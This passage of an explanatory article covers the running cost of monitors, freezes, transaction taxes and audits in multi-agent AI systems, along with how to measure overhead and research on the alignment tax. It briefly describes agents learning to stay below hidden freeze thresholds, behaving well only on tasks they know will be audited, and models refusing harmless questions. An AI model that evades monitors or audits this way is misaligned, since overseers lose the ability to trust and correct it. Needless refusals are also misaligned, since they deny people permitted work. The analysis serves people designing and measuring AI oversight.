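# The running cost of safety mechanisms in multi-agent AI systems

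## What the safety mechanisms are and why they cost something every day

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, under one owner or many, that work together, trade or share resources. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and uses the result to plan the next step, with little human input. Researchers have designed four main kinds of safety mechanism for such systems. Monitors watch what the agents do, freezes halt them, taxes charge them for interacting, and audits check their work afterwards. All four have a running cost, which is the computing power, time or useful work they use up even on the many days when nothing goes wrong.

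A team of coding agents is the most familiar case. A company asks a lead agent to add a payment page to its website. The lead agent starts three workers, one each to write the page, the database code and the tests. The workers edit the same files, so a mistake in the database code soon becomes a problem for the worker writing tests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, reports that commercial coding products already work this way. Outside coding, the firms consulted for the study rarely connected agents to each other on purpose.

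A market of buying agents is a looser arrangement. Thousands of households each have an agent that shops for the cheapest electricity contract. The agents may never exchange a message, but they affect one another through the prices they all react to. Unlike the software company, which can halt its whole coding team whenever it likes, no household can halt the electricity market, so any safety mechanism there has to come from whoever runs the marketplace.

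Most of the concrete designs below come from the Australian study and two other proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes a market for agents that is walled off from the rest of the economy and has safety rules built into it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of agents that runs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter. Both papers present designs and report little or no operating experience.

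### Monitors

A monitor is a program or model that reads what an agent does or computes and raises alerts. In the coding team it might read the commands each worker runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. It can also read the worker's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem.

The cheapest monitors apply fixed rules. Reid and colleagues suggest checking that the data one agent passes to the next has the right format and a sensible range of values, or having a separate model flag outputs that look implausible. A format check costs almost nothing, but a separate model has to process the text again, so its cost grows with every page the agents produce.

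Other monitors watch the system as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose one that tracks transactions, flows of information and the use of computing power across the market for signs that agents are colluding. AgentCity's monitor, the Guardian, converts each agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the agent's usual pattern. Two scoring models from different companies do this separately in case one is faulty, which means paying for two scores.

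### Freezes and delays

A freeze halts an agent, or the whole system, when a threshold is crossed. It is also called a circuit breaker, after the rules that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall sharply.

Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers. Monitors check for warning signs such as a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources, or a burst of newly made tools. The system first responds locally, by raising the price of transactions for the fastest agents or limiting how many requests they can make. As a last resort, it pauses all non-essential activity everywhere. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues don't give numbers for the thresholds. They also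 recommend hiding the trigger conditions, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

In AgentCity, the Guardian freezes a task when an agent's behaviour lies more than two standard deviations from its baseline. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a set of values scatters. Ruan and Zhang put the rate of false positives, which are harmless actions that a safety mechanism flags, blocks or freezes, at 2.28 percent. This is the area under one tail of a bell curve beyond two standard deviations, so it holds only if ordinary behaviour follows a bell curve. Their experiments were still in progress, and the behaviour of real agents may well not fit that shape.

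Taken at face value, this rate means that if a team completes 1,000 harmless tasks a day and the Guardian scores each one once, the Guardian will freeze about 23 of them. Each frozen task then goes to a panel of human adjudicators, which needs a quorum of at least five to lift the freeze. The freeze is automatic and takes a moment, but lifting it takes longer because the panel has to decide.

A mandatory delay is similar to the freeze but needs no trigger. Reid and colleagues propose it for markets in which many agents react to the same signal. Suppose one electricity seller cuts its price slightly and every household's agent switches to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the rush, and all the agents leave together for the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn. A delay between an agent's decision and the purchase slows this cycle and gives sellers and regulators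 time to respond. Reid and colleagues don't specify how long the delay should be, but it applies to every purchase, including the great majority that would have caused no trouble.

### Transaction taxes

A transaction tax is a charge on each interaction between agents, meant to discourage harmful or excessive activity. Sending another message costs an agent almost nothing, so it may haggle endlessly or query the same service thousands of times a minute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small transaction taxes, modelled on the "Tobin taxes" that economists have proposed for financial trades. They add that such taxes have risks and downsides.

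They also describe a more selective charge. Agents in a shared market may all draw on one database, and an agent that fills it with repetitive material makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Under the proposal, an agent pays a fee when it submits new data. Software compares the submission with the database and sets a high fee if, say, 95 percent of it is redundant, and a low one if it is new and verifiable. Collecting the fee also has a cost, because somebody has to run that comparison on every submission.

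The main charge in AgentCity is instead meant to raise money. By default, the system takes 2 percent of the payment for each task, or $20 on a $1,000 job, from the owner whose agent did the work. The money goes towards governance, insurance and blockchain fees. Ruan and Zhang project monthly income of $51,000 from this charge and from forfeited deposits, against spending of $98,700. At the default settings, income would therefore cover only about half of spending, and the system's human overseers would have to adjust the rates.

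A tax differs from the other mechanisms in that someone else receives most of what the payer loses. Value is lost overall when the tax deters a worthwhile query. If a query would have been worth half a cent to a buying agent's owner and the tax is one cent, the agent skips the query, the market collects nothing, and the owner misses out on the half cent of value. This is a deadweight loss, which is value that a charge or rule destroys without anyone else gaining it.

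### Audits

An audit is a closer check of a sample of actions after the fact, with a penalty for any violation found. Checking more than a sample is usually impractical. Ruan and Zhang give the example of a project built from 50 small programs, each linked to three others. An auditor who spends five minutes on each of the 150 links needs 12.5 hours, longer than most such projects take to run. Four projects at once would need 50 hours of auditing, though the agents might finish all four in under two hours.

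The auditor picks actions at random from a log of completed ones, each with a set probability. At a flat rate of 2 percent, a day with 1,000 tasks produces about 20 audits. The auditor can raise the rate for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Selection has to happen after the work is finished, or at least stay secret until then, because an agent that knew which tasks would be audited could behave well only on those.

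The audit deters cheating only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. If auditors check 2 percent of tasks and recognise every violation they see, the penalty for a violation worth $10 must be above $500. This is why both market designs require a deposit in advance. In the design Tomašev and colleagues describe, an agent places a bond in escrow before it takes on high-stakes work, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The agent's owner cannot use that money for anything else while the agent is working.

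Sampling can also test the human overseers. Reid and colleagues recommend occasionally picking completed jobs and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have intervened. This takes up skilled people's time on work that has already gone well.

### Set-up, steady-state and incident costs

The same safety mechanism produces three kinds of cost, so they are easy to confuse. Set-up costs arise once, when engineers build the monitor, choose the thresholds and test the freeze. Steady-state costs continue for as long as the system runs normally. Incident costs arise when something has really gone wrong and people have to stop the agents, investigate, undo the damage and compensate whoever suffered it.

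A mistaken freeze is part of normal operation, even though it looks like an incident while it lasts. Nothing has gone wrong, and a mechanism with a known false-positive rate will regularly produce such freezes.

AgentCity plans to use a blockchain that charges for computation in units called gas, and Ruan and Zhang estimate how much each operation would use. Installing the contract that registers agents takes about 120,000 units, once. Each task then goes through two routine checks, one on the evidence that the work was done and one on the output, which together take about 92,000. Triggering and lifting a freeze takes about 78,000. On a day with 1,000 harmless tasks and 23 mistaken freezes, the routine checks would use 92 million units and the freezes fewer than 2 million. Gas does not measure the hours the human panel spends on those 23 cases, and those hours could easily be the larger expense.

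Steady-state overhead is what a safety mechanism costs per unit of useful work in ordinary operation, excluding set-up and incident costs. It can take the form of extra staff, slower work, or paused work. For example, Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many cases each human reviewer handles. They write that when the load passes that limit, the system has to add reviewers, slow down, or pause its low-priority agents. The operator can choose among these but has to accept at least one.

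Safety mechanisms use extra resources when they add reviewers, spend computing power on a monitoring model, or, as in AgentCity, have several agents carry out the same high-value task so that the results can be compared. These costs are the easiest to see because they appear on an invoice.

When agents slow down, the job still gets done, but later. In a team of agents, the delay can spread. If one coding worker waits an hour for approval, the worker that needs its code waits as well. How much this matters depends on the job. An extra hour may make no difference to an overnight software test, but in a fast-moving market an offer may be gone by then.

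Pausing agents means losing work, and this loss is the hardest to measure. Sometimes a freeze interrupts a harmless task and nobody restarts it. Other work is never attempted. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because an organisation's risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot predict. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agents to narrow, procedural tasks. Logs don't show what the agents might have done outside those limits, so an operator who adds up only the computing bill and the waiting time will underestimate the total cost.

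The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer or user gives up to have an AI system that reliably acts as people intend instead of one that doesn't. Safety checks add to this tax if they make agents slower and more expensive, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents may then lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they concede that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

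### Four views of the cost

Whether the steady-state cost is worth paying is a matter of dispute, and there are four main positions:

- The cost can be made negligible through better design.
- Most of the cost is waste, because in ordinary operation it buys nothing.
- The cost should be treated as it is in computer security, with a fixed budget set against a named threat.
- The cost pays off only in tail events, rare outcomes whose losses are very large compared with ordinary ones.

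## How the running cost is measured

Computing power, time and lost work each need their own measurement. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock, each taking 1,000 actions a day, and their computing power costs $10,000 a day. Together the agents take a million actions in 24,000 agent-hours, so each agent acts about once every 86 seconds, and each action costs one cent.

### Computing power

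Compute overhead is the computing power a safety mechanism uses, divided by the computing power of the activity it watches. A monitor that watches only part of what the agents do adds less than this to the total bill:

increase in the total bill = compute overhead × fraction watched

Suppose the company's monitor has an overhead of 20 percent, roughly the figure that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives for monitoring at OpenAI. If it monitors 30 percent of the traffic, the bill rises by 6 percent, or $600 a day. That 30 percent has to be a share of computing power, not of the number of actions. The riskiest 30 percent of actions might be long ones that use half the computing power, and monitoring them would then add 10 percent to the bill.

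Researchers often measure running cost by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the cost of four defences that protect an agent's stored memories from tampering. The study used token counts because prices change and providers' rate limits distort timings. Token counts work well when the defence runs on the same model as the agent, as it did in this study. If a small, cheap model monitors a large, expensive one, they overstate the cost of monitoring.

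When a system has several safety layers, their overheads multiply if each layer has to process everything the layers beneath it produce. Three layers of 5 percent each then have a combined overhead of 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 − 1, or 15.8 percent. If every layer reads only the agents' own work, the overheads add up, here to 15 percent. Bhowmik found the second pattern. One defence had an overhead of 1.5 percent, another 3.0 percent, and the full stack 4.5 percent (the other two defences made no model calls). The difference is trivial at these levels but not for heavier layers. Three layers of 50 percent each have a combined overhead of 150 percent if they add and 238 percent if they multiply.

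### Delay

A check that has to finish before an action can start adds delay:

time overhead = checks per task × time per check ÷ length of the task without checks

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that takes 0.6 seconds to check each use of a tool. The agents in its tests used tools 4.22 times per task on average, so the checks took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24 percent of the total task time. The company's agents work more slowly. A 0.6-second check before each of their million daily actions would take 167 agent-hours, or 0.7 percent of the daily total. A percentage from one system is therefore a poor guide to another unless the agents work at a similar pace.

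The time overhead can also be much larger than the compute overhead, because an agent waiting for a check uses time but no tokens. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a language model judges a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. These checks raised the cost of fixing a software bug by 38 percent but the time by 79 percent, from 60 seconds to 108. The gap was wider in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), where an agent with the Tool-Guard defence used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long.

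A check that runs alongside the action, or after it, adds no delay. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes checks on a user's request that run either before the agent starts or in parallel with it. It recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when speed matters more. OpenAI warns in the software's documentation that in parallel mode the agent may already have used tokens or called a tool by the time the check flags the request.

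Later checks leave a longer gap. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. One of the company's agents could take about 20 more actions in that time. Parallel and later checks also need computing power, and they slow the agents down if they run on the same machines.

### Wrongful freezes

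Suppose the company's monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions and freezes the agent each time. With a million actions a day, that makes 1,000 wrongful freezes. If each lasts 30 minutes, the company loses 500 of its 24,000 agent-hours, or 2.1 percent. The general formula is:

share of time lost = actions per agent per hour × false-positive rate × hours per freeze

The company could halve the loss by halving the false-positive rate or by lifting each freeze after 15 minutes. The loss also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. Ruan and Zhang's 2.28 percent rate applied to whole tasks. The same rate applied to each of a million actions would mean 22,800 freezes and 11,400 lost agent-hours, nearly half the working day.

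Even a low rate of wrongful freezes per action can affect a large share of the work. If the errors occur at random, a job of 100 actions has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful freeze, and an agent has a 63 percent chance of at least one in a day. Bhowmik saw the same effect in a defence that checked each memory as the agent retrieved it. The defence dropped only 2.2 percent of the memories it checked, but 14.9 percent of the questions put to the agent lost at least one memory.

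Errors aren't always random, however. Another of Bhowmik's defences blocked 9 of 2,250 conversation turns, the same three in each of three runs. If a monitor consistently flags one kind of harmless work, the agents that do that work will be frozen most often, and restarting the task won't help.

The 2.1 percent also covers only the frozen agents. If two other agents sit idle waiting for each frozen agent's output, the company loses 1,500 agent-hours a day, or about 6 percent.

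### Why throughput and delay differ

Throughput is the number of tasks a system finishes per second, and delay is the time each task takes. A safety mechanism can greatly increase delay without changing throughput.

Suppose the company's agents all use one database server, which can handle 100 small tasks a second, and send it 85 a second on average. The simplest model of such a system is the M/M/1 queue. It has a single server, tasks that arrive at random moments, and service times that vary randomly around an average. *Vesta* (2026) applies it to the servers that run language models. In this model,

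mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrival rate)

which here is 1 ÷ (100 − 85) seconds, or 67 milliseconds. The server needs only 10 milliseconds for an average task, and the other 57 are waiting time.

Suppose a safety check makes each task take 10 percent longer. The server's capacity then falls to about 91 tasks a second, and the mean time rises to 169 milliseconds.

| | Without the check | With the check |
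|---|---|---|
| Average work per task | 10 ms | 11 ms |
| Tasks finished per second | 85 | 85 |
| Share of time the server is busy | 85% | 93.5% |
| Mean time in the system | 67 ms | 169 ms |
| Median time in the system | 46 ms | 117 ms |
| Slowest 1% take at least | 307 ms | 779 ms |

The average task now takes two and a half times as long, but throughput is unchanged, so an engineer who measured only throughput would miss the slowdown. The effect depends on how busy the server is. At 20 arrivals a second, the same check would raise the mean time by only 13 percent, from 12.5 to 14.1 milliseconds. A check that made tasks 20 percent longer would reduce capacity to 83 a second, and the backlog would grow by 6,000 tasks an hour. In practice the backlog would stop growing at some point, since agents that are waiting for an answer send fewer new requests, but throughput would then fall as well.

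Real AI servers don't fit the model exactly. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out that they process requests in batches, that requests arrive in bursts, and that service times don't follow the assumed pattern. It gives a more general formula in which the waiting time depends on how much the service times vary. If every task takes the same time, the waits are half as long, but the check still raises the mean time from 38 to 90 milliseconds.

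With agents, simple queue models usually err the other way and underestimate waits, because agents' requests can take anything from milliseconds to minutes. For such traffic, *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) warns that these models badly underestimate the slowest 1 percent of waits. By the general formula, if the standard deviation of the service times is three times their mean, the average wait is five times as long as in the simple model.

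### A sound comparison

The basic method is to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the mechanism. In a small study by Bhowmik, an agent read five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them, first without a defence, then with each of four defences alone, and finally with all four together. Bhowmik ran every version three times and kept the model, questions and grading the same throughout.

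Small departures from this method can inflate the measured running cost. An earlier version of the study reported that one defence lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but the defended agent had answered with a different model from the undefended one. When Bhowmik changed the model without adding a defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported drop.

Repeated runs matter for a similar reason. Two of the defences never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation differed by as much as 9 points from the undefended result. A researcher with a single run on one conversation could easily mistake such a swing for an effect of the defence. Even with three runs, the study could not detect accuracy losses of one or two points, so there may be a small loss even though it found no measurable one.

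A company with several mechanisms should also switch them off one at a time, because testing each one alone can overstate what removing it would save. Suppose two monitors flag the same 1,000 harmless actions a day. Tested alone, each appears to cause 500 agent-hours of freezes. Removing one saves its computing power but prevents no freezes, because the other still flags the same actions.

Results with and without attackers belong in separate columns because only those without attackers measure steady-state overhead. An attack can make the overhead look smaller by causing the undefended agent to use more tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives token counts under attack, and its undefended agent used extra tokens to carry out the attacker's instructions. With Tool-Guard, the defended agent used 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended one when there were no attacks and 1.39 times as many under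 attack. The ratio fell, but the totals imply that the number of extra tokens rose from about 0.4 million to 0.6 million.

Agents that affect one another need a different experimental design. If a researcher in the electricity market imposed a delay on half of the households' agents and compared them with the rest, the delayed agents would change the prices the others face, so neither half would behave as it does when one rule applies to everyone. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how ride-hailing platforms handle this problem. They treat a whole city as one unit and switch a new pricing rule on or off at random, for example each hour for two weeks.

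The weakness of a switchback experiment is carryover, where one period affects the next. If a monitor freezes agents during an "on" hour, their unfinished work may slow the next "off" hour, making the difference between the two look too small. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that carryover severely biases a plain comparison of on and off periods. One remedy it studies is discarding the data from a set time after each switch. This makes the experiment longer, and someone has to judge how long the effects last.

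The results should include the median and the slowest 1 percent as well as the mean. A monitor that adds an hour to one task in a hundred and nothing to the rest adds 36 seconds on average, although no task is delayed by 36 seconds. Slow cases matter especially in a team of agents, because a job with many parallel parts finishes only when the slowest part does.

### How published figures come out too low

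Computer security researchers have long made such measurements, but often with flawed methods. In *SoK*, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues checked 50 papers on software defences, from leading conferences in 2010 and 2015, for 22 kinds of flaw in how they measured performance. The papers had an average of five flaws each, counting cases where the description was too vague to tell, and only one paper had none. The 2015 papers did no better overall than the 2010 ones.

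For each of seven flaws, the table shows the clear cases among the papers the flaw could apply to, and gives an example of how the same mistake might arise in a test of AI agents.

| Flaw found by van der Kouwe and colleagues | Papers | Possible equivalent with agents |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of how much the results vary | 38 of 50 | Reporting a single run |
| Leaving out part of a test suite without good reason | 28 of 42 | Dropping the tasks with the most tool use |
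| Measuring only running time | 23 of 50 | Reporting seconds but not tokens |
| Treating lost throughput as the whole overhead | 16 of 43 | Testing at night, when servers are half idle |
| No proper baseline | 12 of 50 | Comparing with agents that already do extra logging for the monitor |
| False positives or negatives not tested | 6 of 19 | Counting the monitor's tokens but not its freezes |
| Isolated tests presented as overall performance | 6 of 24 | Timing a check without a working agent |

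The throughput flaw is the mistake from the queue example. A server that is busy 10 percent of the time has spare capacity to run a safety check, so it finishes just as many tasks with the check as without it. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend testing under full load or reporting how busy the processor was with and without the defence. Leaving out tests can distort the result just as much, because a single defence's overhead often differed at least tenfold between the least and most affected programs in a suite.

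Isolated tests are useful for finding which part of a mechanism is slow. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed the checks in a multi-agent system over 10,000 repetitions and reported the mean, the median and the slowest 1 percent. The slowest kind of check took about 0.24 milliseconds on average. But the test used a stand-in for the language model, so this figure covers only the checking code. An operator can't use it to work out how many real tasks the check would delay or wrongly stop.

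Some of the errors are plain arithmetic. If a task used to take 5 seconds and now takes 20, the overhead is 300 percent, but dividing the extra 15 seconds by the new total wrongly gives 75 percent. Mistakes can also overstate the overhead. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recalculated the averages in eight papers that had used the wrong kind of mean, and found that four had reported too high an overhead.

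The survey found no evidence of deliberate cheating, but it describes pressure on researchers to stay below fairly arbitrary limits, such as 5 percent overhead. It covers conventional software, so its rates can't simply be applied to AI agents, but developers of agent monitors have the same reason to want low overhead figures.

### What the measurement leaves out

Overhead figures rarely include human review. If a person needs 10 minutes to look into each of the company's 1,000 wrongful freezes, the reviews take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At $60 an hour, they would cost $10,000, as much as the computing power for all 1,000 agents. A false alarm can take up staff time even if it doesn't stop any agents. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within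 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they do, the agents lose no time, but the alert has still taken three teams away from their other work.

Overhead figures also leave out the value of deterred activity. Suppose the company introduces a tax of one cent per query, and its agents make 50,000 fewer queries a day. The computing bill falls, which looks like a saving. An on/off comparison can show the drop in queries but not what the lost queries were worth. If their values were spread evenly between zero and one cent, the average was half a cent and the deadweight loss is $250 a day. The even spread is assumed for convenience, and the company cannot confirm it from its logs. In a simulation the researcher sets the values, so a welfare measure like the one in SWARM, a simulation of interacting agents, can include the loss.

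Deterred work can also distort the measured overhead. If agents respond to a strict monitor by abandoning difficult tasks, the average cost of the tasks they finish may fall. The comparison should therefore use a fixed list of tasks and report how many the agents completed in each condition.

None of these measurements captures the benefit of a safety mechanism. Bhowmik deliberately used conversations without attacks, so the study measured the cost of a defence at 1.5 percent but could not test whether the defence would stop an attack. A longer test on ordinary traffic would not help much. If a serious failure happens once in ten years on average, a two-week trial has about a 1 in 260 chance of including one.

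## The view that the cost can be made negligible

Some researchers think better engineering can keep reducing the cost of safety. They accept that a check on an agent's work may add 20 or 50 percent to the running cost today, but they expect later versions to add 1 percent or less. Part of their evidence comes from efforts to train models that need less monitoring, and the rest comes from the monitors and filters that run while agents work.

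### The alignment tax

According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" goes back to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and he credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the cost of insisting on alignment. People can pay it, for instance because governments require them to or because companies agree among themselves to do so. Researchers can also reduce it by improving the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that already work best.

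Many researchers would rather reduce the tax than rely on firms to coordinate in paying it. A firm that pays it alone may lose so many customers to rivals that it has to drop its safety measures. If the tax is high, firms may therefore deploy unsafe systems even though safe ones exist. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave this as their reason for wanting a training method without a tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

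Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated the cost into three parts. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a capable model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

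For a company that runs agents, only the performance tax is a running cost. The other two arise before the agents start work, and they have been fairly small. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained on human feedback, took 5 to 20 percent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it started from. He wrote that most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size, though a larger and more expensive model justifies a larger effort, such as a bigger team. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and by late 2022 OpenAI could complete the process in three.

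Leike also proposed expressing lost ability as a running cost. If an aligned model needs T percent more computing power in use to match the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. In his other example, the model writes four answers for 10 percent of tasks. Leike puts this tax at 40 percent, but by his definition it is 30 percent, because the other 90 percent of tasks still use the normal amount of computing power, which brings the total to 130 percent of normal.

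How low the tax has to be depends on the competition. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive for companies selling access to language models, because their customers can easily switch. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he added that the products also differed in other ways. A far higher tax may be bearable where companies aren't competing for customers. If AI systems did the alignment research for each new model, and that research cost 1 percent as much as developing the model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise the cost of the research to only 11 percent of the cost of development.

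### Early results from training

The first measurements were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested one of the simplest methods, putting a 4,600-word text before every request. The text contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two programming tests, it made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes lost a little accuracy. Changing the questions' formatting had a much larger effect than adding the text.

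The method has its own running cost, since the model has to process those 4,600 words with each request. Askell and colleagues removed this cost by training a model to respond as if the text were there, a technique they called context distillation. This replaced the running cost with a set-up cost but slightly reduced quality: people who compared the two versions preferred the one with the full text about 53 percent of the time. Askell and colleagues also warned that measures stronger than a prompt might well cost more.

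Ouyang and colleagues used a stronger measure. They collected people's rankings of model answers and trained GPT-3 to produce answers like those people ranked highly. This made it worse at several standard tests. They then repeated the training with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, to help it keep its earlier skills. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each question came with a few worked examples.

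| Test | GPT-3 | After training on human feedback | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Completing a description (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the old text recovered about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and all of it on the other two tests. The remedy roughly doubled the training time, but the whole run still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or 1.6 percent. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.)

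The recovery was less complete when the questions came without worked examples, which is often how agents receive their instructions. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the model trained on human feedback scored 13.1. The model with the mixed training scored 15.2, regaining only about 2 of the 14 lost points.

For many users the alignment tax was negative. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A small model costs far less to run, so in this case alignment saved money. But the training mostly taught the model to do what users asked, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Teaching a model when to refuse may carry a higher tax.

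### The tax on reasoning models

Later models learned to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal training affects such models. They further trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable answers. In one version of the set, the answers had a short, fixed line of thought followed by a flat refusal. The other version, drawn from the SafeChain collection, had long chains of thought. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions, and on 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training set.

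| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model reasoning worse than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its results on two other models varied. One lost a single point on the science questions, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other lost 8 points and became very slightly more harmful.

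These losses can be converted into a running cost of the kind Leike described. If an agent could recognise every failure and try again with the same chance of success, a fall in accuracy from 63.4 to 56.3 percent would mean 13 percent more attempts per solved problem. A fall to 32.5 percent would mean 95 percent more. The real increase would probably be higher, because the model may no longer be able to solve some problems it used to solve, however many times it tries.

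The training took 10 minutes with the short refusals and 15 with SafeChain, on eight processors, so a very small development tax can accompany a very large performance tax. Keeping the training so brief may even have contributed to the performance loss, because Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, without adding mathematics or science, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had mixed in ordinary text. Their figures are good evidence that careless safety training carries a large performance tax, but they don't establish how small that tax could be.

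Researchers have since tried many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including shortening the chains of thought in the safety examples and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while training the rest of the model to refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier methods had reduced the loss in performance but that a slight loss remained.

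Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that they have effectively eliminated it. At each step of training, they calculate one adjustment to the model's parameters that would make it safer and another that would make it reason better. Each adjustment is a gradient, a list of numbers that gives a direction of change. If the two directions conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

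corrected safety gradient = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ |g_r|²] × g_r

Here g_s is the safety gradient, g_r is the reasoning gradient, and the dot stands for their inner product, which is negative when they conflict. For example, if a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (1, −1) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 1), the inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (1, 0). The corrected gradient still makes the model safer by changing the first parameter, but it omits the change to the second that would have harmed reasoning.

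Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning. The mathematical guarantee, however, holds only approximately, for small steps, and covers only the skills represented in the reasoning data, which consists of mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. An agent's skill at comparing electricity contracts, for example, is not covered unless the developer adds examples of it. The correction can also weaken the safety training where the conflict is severe, so Sun and colleagues choose the reasoning examples that conflict least with it.

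### Safety from the start of training

Another approach is to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining, when it first learns from text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models pick up bad behaviour partly from the many stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave one model extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then described such situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one.

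The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the extra documents. On questions about situations that Tice and colleagues had not written documents about, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Most of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining also gave most of the benefit, so a developer does not have to restart pretraining.

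The extra documents add nothing to the cost of each answer, but they lower average performance across seven tests of ability by up to 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal tax. Whether the loss is minimal for an operator depends on the work. By the earlier retry calculation, an agent whose success rate fell from 84 to 80 percent would need 5 percent more attempts. Small losses also accumulate in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 61 percent of 50-step jobs without a mistake, but at 98 percent per step it completes only 36 percent. A monitor that adds 1 percent to running costs and leaves the agent's ability unchanged could then be cheaper. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the size of both the benefit and the loss in a large working agent is uncertain.

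### Who pays the tax

An average can hide large differences between users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared the cost of safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, since these are the most likely to provoke a needless refusal. For each of four models, another AI model compared answers from the normal version and a version without safety training, and picked the more helpful one. The safety cost in a language is the share of questions on which the version without safety training won.

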